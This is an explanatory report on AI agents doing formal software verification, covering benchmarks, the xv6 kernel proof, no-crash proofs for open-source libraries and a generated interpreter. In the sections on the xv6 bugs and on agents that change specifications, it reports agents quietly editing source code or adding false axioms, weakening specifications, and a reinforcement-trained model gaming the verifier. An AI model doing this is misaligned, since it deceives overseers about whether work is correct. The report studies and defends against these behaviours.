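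How a benchmark judges specifications can change the result just as much. CLEVER has 161 problems in Lean, each requiring a specification, code and a proof. It accepts a specification only if the system can prove it equivalent to a reference written by a person. The original evaluation solved one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, solved 59 with Claude Opus 4.6. They also found that 80 of the 161 references were faulty, and the CLEVER team agreed.

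Claude wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the problems, according to the AI agents' own judgement, which the researchers inspected. It completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%) when any valid specification counted.

Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark avoids this difficulty by supplying the specification, so the model writes only the code and proof. It is also much larger, with 12,504 specifications. The main results are 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

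These scores date from September 2025. Bursuc and colleagues suggested that Lean came last because models had learned it mainly from mathematics. Opus 5.5's Lean proofs for VeriContest show how much models have improved at Lean since then.

Progress is easier to follow on DafnyBench, where a model must restore the hints removed from 782 Dafny programs. The best score for a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in September 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% with a repair loop. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that restoring hints is a local task and does not fully test whether a model can build proofs across a repository.

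Silva and colleagues designed SeVerus to test agents on longer proofs. They take a verified Rust system and remove more of its proofs at each level. At the first level, one lemma lacks a proof. At the last, the agent has only the code, the definitions and the specification, and has to find every lemma itself, whereas VeruSAGE-Bench supplies the lemmas.

| Benchmark | What the AI system writes | Tasks | Attempts or budget | Newest score |
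|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Missing proof hints | 782 | Repair loop | 92.7% |
| Vericoding | Code and proof | 12,504 | 5 attempts for most tasks | Dafny 67.5%, Verus 30.9%, Lean 17.9% |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proof | 161 | Agents with Lean tools | 36.6% by its own rule, 96.2% of feasible problems if any valid specification counts |
| VeriContest, proof only | Proof | 1,007 | 40 checks per theorem | 100% |
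| VeriContest, end to end | Specification, code and proof | 1,006 | 1 attempt | 6.76% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Proof, with lemmas supplied | 849 | $13.65 per task on average | 93.9% |
| SeVerus | Proof and all its lemmas | 60 sampled | $5 per attempt | 52 of 60 |
| Vero | Code and proof for a repository | 43 | 90 minutes | 27 of 43 |

GPT-6 Sol completed 52 of the 60 proofs in the SeVerus benchmark but could reliably solve only 35% of the levels. The eight proofs it could not complete have at least 86 levels each and account for most of the benchmark's levels. Sol reached level 23 of the longest, an 894-level proof that four programs managing the same computer cluster are safe and eventually reach a stable state.

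It might have gotten further with a bigger budget, since nearly all of its failures used up the $5 limit. But GPT-6 Luna never reached the limit and still got only as far as level 27 on that proof.

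## What has AI verified so far, and what did it take?

Complete programs are much larger than benchmark problems and, unlike most of those problems, usually don't come with a formal specification. In 2026, AI agents nevertheless finished proofs covering an operating system kernel and 123 open-source libraries, none of which had been written with verification in mind. An agent also generated a small processor interpreter and its proof in half an hour.

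### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small operating system in the style of Unix, which MIT uses for teaching. Despite its size, it runs programs on several processor cores at once, stores files on a disk and recovers them after a power failure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it in Rocq with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines. The two MIT researchers finished it in 102 days, starting from little more than an idea.

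seL4, a kernel of similar size, took 22.7 person-years. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked on every one of the 102 days, they would have spent about 200 person-days, which is less than one person's working year. The comparison isn't exact. They could build on Iris, an existing logic for concurrent programs, and on an official model of the processor, while the seL4 team had to make many of its own tools. On the other hand, the xv6 proof includes the start-up and assembly code, which the seL4 proof assumes to be correct.

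The main theorem describes what a user sees on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the output can only be `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as the kernel running out of memory. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them. Suppose the user writes "again" to a file f, turns the machine off and on, and types `cat f | grep a`, which prints every line of f that contains an "a". The output must then be "again".

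A lot has to go right before the two words in the first example appear, even though the example looks trivial. A program called init has to start the shell, which reads the command and creates a new process for it. The kernel has to load the right file from disk, set up the process's memory, divide the cores among running programs and pass each letter to the console. A bug at any of these stages could change the output and make the theorem false. The theorem also has to hold for every order in which eight cores can interleave their steps, and for a power failure at any moment.

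The console theorem rests on a theorem about the kernel alone, which proves that the kernel keeps its invariants whatever programs people run on it. No program can therefore corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent after a crash. These guarantees hold even when a user does something the console theorem doesn't cover. For example, the command `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell, so the console may then show anything, but the kernel remains intact.

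The theorem covers only what must never happen. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it prints. They have not proved any liveness property, such as that every process keeps making progress. They also have not proved that one process cannot learn another's data, so a kernel that leaked passwords between programs might still satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't rule out deadlock, where two cores each wait for a lock that the other holds, but the specifications of the kernel's functions require it to take its basic locks in a fixed order, which in practice prevents deadlock among them.

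### Why the proof is about the binary

Kaashoek and Zeldovich compiled their code with GCC and proved their theorem about the file it produced, so they did not need a verified compiler such as CompCert. If GCC had introduced an error that broke the theorem, they could not have finished the proof. This removes the compiler, assembler and linker from the trusted computing base. They also did not have to define the meaning of C mathematically, which the seL4 and CompCert teams both had to do.

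A proof at this level has to account for compiler optimisations, such as the way GCC handles a division by 360. The kernel keeps its processes in a table with 360 bytes per entry, and at one point it works out an entry's position by dividing its distance from the start of the table by 360. Because division is slow, GCC replaces it with two faster steps. The compiled code first divides by 8 by shifting the binary digits three places, then divides by 45 by multiplying by a huge constant.

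This works because computer arithmetic wraps around. With 8-bit numbers, which wrap around at 256, the constant would be 165, because 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1. The product wraps around to 1, so multiplying by 165 undoes a multiplication by 45. For example, 90 × 165 = 14,850 = 58 × 256 + 2, which wraps around to 2, the same as 90 ÷ 45. The trick does not give the quotient for numbers that are not multiples of 45, so the proof has to use the fact that the distance is always a multiple of 360, as well as the arithmetic.

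People would find it extremely tedious to reason this way about 8,725 instructions. Even a small change to the source can shift addresses throughout the binary and break many proofs, but the agents repaired them within several hours each time.

Leaving out the compiler means trusting a description of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used RISC-V International's official model, which is written in a language called Sail and describes the individual steps of fetching, decoding and executing each instruction. They added their own models of the shared memory, the disk controller and other devices. To test the combined model, they ran short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and proved in Rocq that the model could produce every outcome they saw. This is good evidence, but a test can reveal a missing behaviour only if the hardware shows it during the test.

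### What the researchers designed themselves

The agents wrote the proofs and helped write the specifications of individual functions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework, MachCSL, and were closely involved in choosing the layers and abstractions. Their prompts were about three times as long in total as their paper, which is over 45 pages long.

The framework mainly makes concurrency manageable. When two cores each add 1 to a shared counter, one of the additions can be lost, much as two overlapping orders could oversell the shop's stock. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which a core must acquire before using the counter and release afterwards. But a direct proof would still have to consider every possible sequence of the two cores' steps, and with eight cores, interrupts and a disk controller, there are far too many sequences to list.

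MachCSL avoids this through ownership. The proof of a function may rely on the contents of a memory location only if the function owns it, and no two functions can have exclusive ownership of the same location at once. The lock itself is a word of memory with the following invariant:

*either the word is 0 and the lock owns the counter, or the word is 1 and the lock does not own it*

To acquire the lock, a core writes 1 into the word and reads the old value in one indivisible instruction. If the old value was 0, the function acquiring the lock now owns the counter. If it was 1, another function owns the counter, and the core tries again. A function that owns the counter can add 1 to it as if the machine had only one core, and the function's proof can treat the addition the same way. Releasing the lock gives up ownership of the counter and sets the word to 0. A general theorem about the logic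 then combines the separate proofs into a statement about every possible order of events.

The agents were good at finding a proof once a function had a clear specification and the ownership of shared memory was settled, but they were bad at getting to that point. In the file system, for example, they wrote specifications directly about the bytes on the disk, and these specifications became so long and fragile that the proofs stalled. The agents finished the proofs after the researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file record, a directory and a directory tree.

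Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas and case distinctions for days without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame themselves, because each time they had not fully understood the problem they were setting. They threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the kernel, including the recovery of files after a crash, needed three attempts each.

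Adding agents sometimes helped when giving one agent more time did not. One agent spent about two days revising its design for the part of the kernel that keeps disk blocks in memory, and found new problems with every revision. The researchers then had two other agents review the design. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent completed the proof in roughly two hours.

Nobody had to read the 1.6 million lines, since Rocq checks them. The researchers also didn't have to check the specifications of individual functions very carefully, because the final theorem doesn't mention them and Rocq rejects the final proof if two of them conflict. But somebody still has to read the theorem and the hardware model, and somebody had to invent MachCSL. The agents did most of the proving, which is the work that made seL4 so expensive, but the project still needed people with the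 kind of expertise that Kleppmann thinks only a few hundred people have.

### Thirteen bugs

The project found ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in its `grep` program. In one kernel bug, a command to kill process number 0, which doesn't exist, marked an unused slot in the process table as killed, so a later process could die for no reason. In another, the kernel omitted an instruction that clears old code when a program starts, so a core could execute code from an earlier program. In a third, creating too many links to one file overflowed a counter, after which deleting a link crashed the kernel.

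Another bug could lose an inode, the record on disk that describes a file. Unix systems let a program keep using a file after someone deletes it, so the kernel may free the inode only when no directory lists the file and no program has it open. xv6 counts an inode's users in memory. When a program finishes with a file, the function `iput` lowers the count by one. If that was the last user of a deleted file, `iput` also frees the inode on disk.

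The mistake was in the order. `iput` freed the inode on the disk first and lowered the count afterwards. Here is one way in which that could go wrong:

1. Program A closes a deleted file. `iput` finds that A is the only user and frees the inode on the disk. The count is still 1.
2. On another core, program B creates a file and gets the same inode, since the disk now lists it as free. The count rises to 2.
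3. B immediately deletes its file and closes it. `iput` finds a count of 2, which means that someone else is still using the inode, so it lowers the count to 1 and does not free anything.
4. The first call to `iput` resumes and lowers the count to 0. It has already done its check, so it doesn't free the inode again.

The disk now lists the inode as taken, although no directory contains it and no program uses it. It stays that way until the next reboot, when xv6 looks for orphaned inodes. A test would trigger this bug only if two cores reached the right lines at nearly the same time, and even then nothing would crash.

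The bug came to light through a proof about a different function, `ialloc`, which allocates inodes. For a short time, `ialloc` holds no lock on the inode it has just taken, so the proof must show that nothing else can change the inode during that time. The agent could not prove this claim because it was false. On one attempt the agent edited the kernel's source, and on another it added the claim as an axiom, but it didn't report a bug. The researchers' safeguards caught both changes. A failed proof is therefore a useful sign of a bug, but for now a person may be needed to recognise it.

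The remaining two bugs were in software the researchers relied on. One was in the tool that translates the Sail model into Lean, and an agent found it while porting the finished proof from Rocq. The other was in the official processor model itself. A processor marks an entry in its memory map when a program uses the corresponding page. The model wrote the marked entry back without checking that it was still valid, so an entry that another core had just deleted could reappear. The model's developers agreed it was a mistake.

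That error was relatively harmless because it made the model behave worse than it should, which blocked a proof. A model that behaved better than real hardware would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed but be wrong.

### Turning fuzz tests into specifications

Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a lot about one system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes proving one modest property of many programs instead. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification firm, and published the results on 22 October 2026. Zeldovich is also one of the paper's 15 authors.

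The first problem is that existing libraries have no formal specifications, and writing one for each would take a long time. Many do have fuzz tests, which run a library on very many generated inputs in search of crashes. The libraries in this project all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually tests open-source software this way. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to the library. For an image decoder, the bytes would stand for an image file, though most of the inputs would not be valid images.

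Fuzz tests are written on the belief that no input should crash the library, and Claude turned that belief into a formal specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for inputs under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code, such as that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. If a fuzz test includes an assertion, the proof covers that condition as well as crashes.

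Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Like the xv6 proof, these proofs are in Rocq and concern compiled RISC-V code. They total about 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library. That is almost as long as the proof for the whole xv6 kernel, for a much weaker property. The length probably reflects how agents write proofs more than how hard the proofs are. Kaashoek and Zeldovich encouraged their agents to spell out each step, because Rocq can check such proofs faster than short ones that require a search.

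The figure of 123 libraries is a count of successes, not a success rate. Calling them "verified libraries" would also overstate the result, because each proof covers only the code that its entry point can reach. There are about two entry points per library, and a library may contain many functions that no fuzz test calls.

The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") that Claude found hundreds of bugs, and that it also fixed bugs itself and then proved the corrected versions. In one library, a counter could drop below zero during decompression, which could make the program write outside its allowed memory. Another bug was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

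The most telling example is a bug in an image decoder that took an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger. Fuzzers could have run for years without finding it, because they usually work with small inputs and limited memory to try more inputs per second. A proof covers large inputs as well as small ones. Another bug, an out-of-bounds read, depended on the order of several file operations, which is also hard to hit by chance.

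According to РБК-Украина, the guarantees cover only single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs in a modelled Linux environment. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover races like the one that loses an inode in xv6. A statically linked program contains all the code it needs in one file, whereas most programs on a Linux computer load shared libraries when they start. For the guarantees to hold, the model of Linux also has to match what the real system does when a program opens a file or requests memory.

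Most phones and servers use Arm or x86 chips, so the binary that people run is usually not the one that Claude verified. Fixing a bug in the source code helps users on any processor. But because the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base, the proof does not carry over to an Arm binary, where another compilation could introduce a new error.

These proofs mostly cover only the two most basic properties, no crash and memory safety, so an image decoder that turned every picture black would pass. They are still useful, because memory errors are among the bugs that attackers exploit most, and nobody had to invent a specification to prove their absence. РБК-Украина reports that Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to substantially reduce the cost for critical components.

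### An interpreter generated with its proof

Both projects verified code that people had written. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) also had an agent write the code. They asked for an interpreter, a program that carries out another processor's instructions in software. It had to cover the 47 basic instructions of a 32-bit RISC-V chip. Claude Opus 4.7 finished within 30 minutes, with no human intervention after it received the requirements.

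The SPDDwL system begins by splitting the program in two. Rocq's programming language is made for pure functions, which compute a result from their inputs and do nothing else. The agent therefore writes as much of the program as possible as pure functions in Rocq and proves them there. A separate tool translates them into C++. Everything else, such as reading files and printing, goes into an ordinary C++ layer without a proof. The verified part came to 1,859 lines of Rocq, which the tool translated into 2,848 lines of C++.

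A program uses the instruction JALR to jump to a function and record where to return. JALR adds an offset to the number in a register, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0 and jumps to the resulting address. It also stores the address of the next instruction, which is 4 higher than the current address. With a current address of 100, a register value of 203 and an offset of 4, the sum is 207, so JALR jumps to 206 and stores 104.

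The agent broke this down into separate properties. The stored address must be right, the new address must be right, and the new address's last binary digit must be 0. The instruction must also change nothing else, which is easy to forget. Without that property, an interpreter could store 104, jump to 206 and also wipe an unrelated register, and the proof would still succeed. The agent also proved rules for the whole interpreter, for example that there are always 32 registers and that register 0 always contains 0.

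The agent wrote both the code and the specification, which makes the proof a weaker check. The specification computes the new address with almost the same formula as the code, and both use the same helper function for negative offsets. If the agent had misunderstood negative offsets, both would have been wrong in the same way, and Rocq would still have accepted the proof. The interpreter passed all 265 tests, but a language model wrote those too. Twelve hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes or hangs, but this would not reveal a wrong result. A proof against the official Sail model, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich used, would be a much better check.

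Fang and Xiong also assume that the tool translating Rocq into C++ is correct. Their trusted computing base therefore includes both that tool and the compiler, which the other two projects worked hard to remove from theirs.

They gave the agent the same task and the same 30 minutes with Dafny, and it failed. They attribute this to Rocq showing exactly what remains to be proved after a failed step, whereas Dafny's solver often ran out of time. That is plausible, but it rests on one run with each tool. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues found that models did far better in Dafny than in Lean, even though Lean, like Rocq, shows what remains to be proved. However, their tasks were much smaller than an interpreter, and their models were older.

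The interpreter needed under 2,000 lines and xv6 needed 1.6 million, partly because the agent could write the interpreter in a way that was easy to reason about. For instance, it represented the processor's memory as a plain list of addresses and values, which is simple but slow to search. The agent also didn't have to deal with concurrency, hardware or machine code.

### How much people had to do

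Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports on a proof about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal chat app. Agents running Gemini 4 Carbon first defined in Lean how an Arm processor and a Linux process behave. They and the researchers then drafted specifications of the cryptography, which led to about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect that reasoning to the compiled library, instruction by instruction. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

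| Software | Property proved | Origin of the specification | Lines of proof | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel | The console shows only permitted output, and the kernel keeps its invariants | The researchers, with agents helping on individual functions | 1.6 million | Two researchers designed the framework and guided the agents for 102 days |
| 123 libraries | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB | Existing fuzz tests | About 180 million | Earlier developers wrote the tests, and a team set up the method |
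| libsignal | The compiled cryptography matches its specification | Researchers and agents together | 6.5 million | Set the scope, helped with specifications and reviewed the flagged 1% |
| RISC-V interpreter | Each instruction has the specified effect and no other | The agent, from a description in plain English | 1,859, including the code | Wrote the requirements |

The amount of human work seems to depend more on how much of the specification was new than on the number of lines. The libraries have over a hundred times as much proof as xv6 but didn't take proportionally more work. For xv6, the researchers had to decide what a correct operating system does at every level, from the console down to the memory map. For the libraries, other people had already defined correct behavior years earlier, in tests that were later used in the proof. The interpreter took the least work because Fang and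 Xiong left the specification to the agent. That also gives a cautious user the least reason to rely on its proof, even though the proven property is stronger than the one for the libraries.

Readers can also mistake a strong result about a component for a result about the whole product. The libsignal proof covers the library with a little scaffolding around it, but Tom's Hardware concludes from it that Signal is safe. A chat app can leak messages in many other ways, such as through the screen, the backups or the phone's operating system.

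The large proofs all concern established software, while the one program that an agent generated from scratch is tiny. The proof methods work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code, but newly generated software lacks the record of what people expect from it that established software has. For xv6, that record includes decades of Unix conventions, and for the libraries, it includes fuzz tests written by their own developers. When an agent generates a new component, somebody still has to specify what it should do.

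## Who checks that the specification says what was wanted?

A proof checker confirms that code meets its formal specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. This limit matters more as proofs get cheaper. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for VeriContest, it proved the theorems at a median cost of $1.20 each, and 71% of the proofs passed the first official check. Experts had already reviewed those specifications, but a team building something new has no reviewed specifications to start from.

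Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck in verification has moved to specification and modelling. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, somebody has to decide which property to prove, such as memory safety or first-in-first-out order. They also have to decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory and which operations to treat as indivisible. If they choose the wrong property, a valid proof won't show that the queue does what was wanted.

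### Wrong programs that pass

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list. Here is a wrong version of it in Dafny, where `|nums|` is the length of the list:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  return 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7 it returns 0. Like the faulty stock function without its postconditions, it still passes verification.

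If an AI system now adds the postcondition `ensures result >= 0`, the program that always returns 0 still passes. Dafny would also reject a correct program, because the largest number in a list can be negative, as −3 is in the list −3, −5.

A good specification needs two postconditions:

```
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= result
```

A specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list must require that the result comes from the list and that no number in the list is larger. For the list 5, 3, 7, the function could return a million without the first requirement, or 3 without the second.

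A specification can also be vacuous because no input satisfies its precondition, in which case every program meets it. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from mathematics, in which researchers asked a language model to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

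People make such mistakes too, even in well-known projects. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers verified in Dafny. The code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification didn't require this. When other researchers disabled the part that filters out duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

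### What verified samples actually prove

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often AI-written programs pass verification without a meaningful specification. They rebuilt an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny code and the Dafny compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval, a popular benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts.

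They then checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition tied to a named specification. For `Max`, such a postcondition would refer to a separate definition of a correct maximum. Of the accepted programs, 1.9% had one, 3.4% had some other postcondition, and 94.7% had no postcondition. On two other sets of Python tasks, 2.7% and 2.3% had a postcondition tied to a named specification.

The researchers state two caveats to the 1.9% figure. First, the prompt, which they copied from the original system, contained an example method without a postcondition. The example put the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model followed the example, so the experiment reveals little about what it would write if asked for postconditions. Second, the check is purely syntactic. It rejects a useful postcondition such as `r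 == 2 * x` because it doesn't name a separate definition, but accepts a postcondition that names a definition that is always true.

The 94.7% is therefore the more informative number, since it doesn't depend on how the model organised its specification. Most of these programs were correct, as 92.6% of all samples passed HumanEval's basic tests. But the evidence for their correctness came from those tests, and verification in Dafny added very little.

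Requiring a named specification doesn't ensure that a verified program does what was wanted. Vempaty and colleagues' own seven-agent system rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to one. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 simple tasks, it produced 1,080 fully verified programs, of which 124 (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On VeriContest's LeetCode problems, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust would produce the same failures.

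The specifications were often poor even when the programs were right. Of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 had specifications that passed all of VeriContest's checks, which examine the preconditions and postconditions separately.

### Agents that change the specification

An agent that can't prove a program correct can change the specification instead, if it has permission to edit it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had this problem early in their work on the xv6 kernel, when they kept each function's specification, proof and invariants in a single file. Agents often changed a specification to make the proof easier. They also redefined the concepts it used, which made some postconditions less useful or vacuous.

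The researchers then gave each function four files. The first three contain its specification, a description of its machine instructions, and its proof. The fourth links that proof to the proofs of any functions the function calls, so that they all rely on the same specifications. With separate files, the agents could tell which ones they should leave alone.

But the file structure only guides the agents. The final proof about the whole system is a stronger protection, because it fails if a weakened specification no longer guarantees something that other functions need. It does not protect the specification of a function that nothing else depends on.

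Locking the specification in advance prevents an agent from weakening it, but doesn't help if it was weak to begin with. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a model received rewards for programs that the verifier accepted. Its outputs soon became short and repetitive. Some postconditions were so weak that a trivial program satisfied them. Others contained a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it. In both cases, the model met the specification without altering it.

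Ye and colleagues guard against both problems in their Vero benchmark. They mark the regions of each file that an agent may edit, then use a rule-based detector and a language model to look for additions that make the proofs trivial.

Not every project has had this trouble. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalise 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments in Lean. The team told Claude never to change a definition or theorem statement without explicit instructions, and never caught it cheating. When a mistake in a definition had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version from the paper. That is encouraging, but it is one team's experience, and a program can easily compare two files to check that the definitions and theorem statements are unchanged.

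### Testing a specification

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) warns that an agent can cheat an evaluation that checks only whether a specification compiles. Better methods look for wrong programs or results that the specification would accept.

The most direct check is to run the postcondition on examples, where it should accept every correct result and reject every wrong one. Xie and colleagues built a tool for this called Post2Exe, which turns postconditions into ordinary Rust programs. They collected wrong results by running faulty versions of each solution and by altering correct results directly. A typical problem in VeriContest has about 270 correct examples and 2,600 wrong ones.

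Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark, although people had already reviewed the specifications for completeness. One of the benchmark's problems is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer −9, −8.

Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions. A computer can't run a condition about infinitely many values, so people had to review the rest. A postcondition that omits a requirement will also pass if none of the examples covers that requirement.

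Another method, mutation testing, makes small changes to the program and runs the verifier on each altered version, or mutant. If the specification is thorough, most mutants should fail verification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies this method to a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote the function's specification, which had two faults. The postcondition covered only lowercase letters and accepted any capital letter as the result, so "a" could become "Q". The precondition excluded valid characters such as "+".

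This specification scored 0.36, compared with 0.94 for an exact postcondition and 0.09 for an empty specification. The scores rank the three correctly, but they don't show that this specification's postcondition is too weak and its precondition too strict. The empty specification scored above zero only because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated range check in a mutant. A score can also be too low, because a mutant that passes may behave exactly like the original program, and its passing is then no evidence of a weak specification.

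DafnyCert, the tool by Silva, Amaral and colleagues, replaces the score with evidence that anyone can recheck. It calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input, and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Because Dafny uses only the specification of a function when checking its callers, it has to prove the following for every permitted input x, where Q is the postcondition:

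*if Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂*

The good specification of `Max` passes because it allows only one result for each list. Suppose y₁ and y₂ both satisfy it for the same list. Since y₁ is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds y₂, y₁ ≤ y₂. By the same argument, y₂ ≤ y₁, so they are equal. The proof fails with the postcondition `result >= 0`, which allows both 0 and 7.

A failed proof might only mean that the solver needs help, so the tool then looks for evidence that the specification is weak by searching for a mutant that also satisfies it and an input for which the mutant and the original give different results. One function in the study computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its only postcondition is that the result is not negative. If the ladder's single rung is at height 463 and the longest allowed step is 1, the function returns 462. A mutant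 that always returns 0 also passes verification, which proves that the specification is weak.

The researchers applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. The tool settled 91.3% automatically, and the researchers produced certificates for the rest. Only 587 of the specifications were strong. Among single-method files in VeriEquivBench, where the labels come from a language model's work, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. People labelled the 218 specifications from the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, much more accurately, but 19 of those they considered strong were weak. These methods are small and self-contained, so people would probably miss more weak specifications in a large system.

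A weak specification can be correct. For example, a route planner may be allowed to return any of several equally short routes. A strong specification can also be wrong for the task, as "return the smallest number" is for `Max`, even though it allows only one result, just as "return the largest" does. The table shows how the methods would handle four faulty specifications of `Max`, assuming that the program satisfies the faulty specification.

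| Fault in the specification | Running it on examples | Mutating the program | DafnyCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires only that the result is not negative | Accepts the wrong answer 0 for 5, 3, 7, which exposes the fault | A mutant that returns another constant passes, which exposes the fault | Weak |
| Requires only that no number in the list is larger than the result | Exposes the fault if a wrong answer is too large | A mutant that adds 1 to the result passes, which exposes the fault | Weak |
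| Asks for the smallest number | Rejects the correct answer 7, which exposes the fault | Misses it | Strong |
| Has a precondition that forbids negative numbers | Exposes the fault if an example contains one | Misses it | Strong |

Mutation and DafnyCert miss the last two faults because neither uses the original request. Examples reflect the request if whoever wrote them understood it.

### Using existing code as the specification

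If a correct program already exists, the specification can require a new version to give the same outputs. A slow program that sorts the list and returns the last number could serve as the specification for a faster `Max`. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses this idea for agents that speed up code. The agent must write a faster function f′ and prove that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x, where f is the original function.

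This catches every change in the result, including in cases that nobody thought to list, but it preserves every bug in the original. The original program also has to be in Lean before an agent can prove anything about it. The system in the paper translates programs from C, C++, Go and Rust, then compares the two versions on test inputs, so a translation error that the tests miss would become part of the specification.

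A team might instead ask a model to read the code and write a specification for it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when the code may be wrong. They used 1,403 C programs written by people for programming contests, and 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. They gave three models each program and a description of the task, without saying whether the program was correct.

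Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a specification that matched the task and exposed the error. GPT-5.5's specifications let 33 faulty programs pass verification. In 27 of these cases, the specification described the program's wrong behaviour as correct, and in the other six it was too weak to rule that behaviour out. Far more often, verification failed, but the specification was wrong or too complicated to judge. The team would at least have reason to recheck the work after such a failure, whereas the 33 programs that passed would appear finished.

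These results probably understate what current models can do. The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode, and their method couldn't classify 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, some of which may have been good.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust easy proofs. For the correct programs, the models' specifications passed verification 22.7% of the time when the models were given only the code, and 18.5% when they were also given the description. One task was to count the cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows by one layer at a time. The program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. The proof was immediate, but it showed only that the function computes its own formula.

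When GPT-5.5 was also given the description, it defined the count layer by layer, with the nth diamond having 4(n − 1) more cells than the one before. That definition is much closer to the task, and a proof would have shown that the formula is right. But the proof requires induction, and the solver couldn't find it on its own.

### Is a specification easier to review than code?

A person who knows what the software is for can catch faults that these methods miss, but has to read the specification closely. Dalal found that Claude's definitions contained errors that were easy to overlook. Claude often confused the order of "for every" and "there is". The statement "for every lock there is a key" is much weaker than "there is a key that opens every lock", but in Lean the two look very similar. Claude also defined attackers that were too weak, because they did not retain information that a real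 attacker would have by that stage of the protocol. A proof of security against such an attacker is valid but guarantees less security than it appears to.

The team found most of these errors only after building a page that showed each Lean statement next to its English version. Dalal recommends building such a tool early. Next time, he would also write the definitions and theorem statements by hand and use the model only for the proofs.

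Language models can help with the review, but Tolmach and Klaus cite research in which the models missed a quarter of the faults in specifications for Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues had more success with an easier task, using agents to review their translations of existing specifications into a new notation. The agents reviewed many of the translations that tests couldn't check and found no errors, but they could compare each translation with a trusted original, which isn't possible for a new specification.

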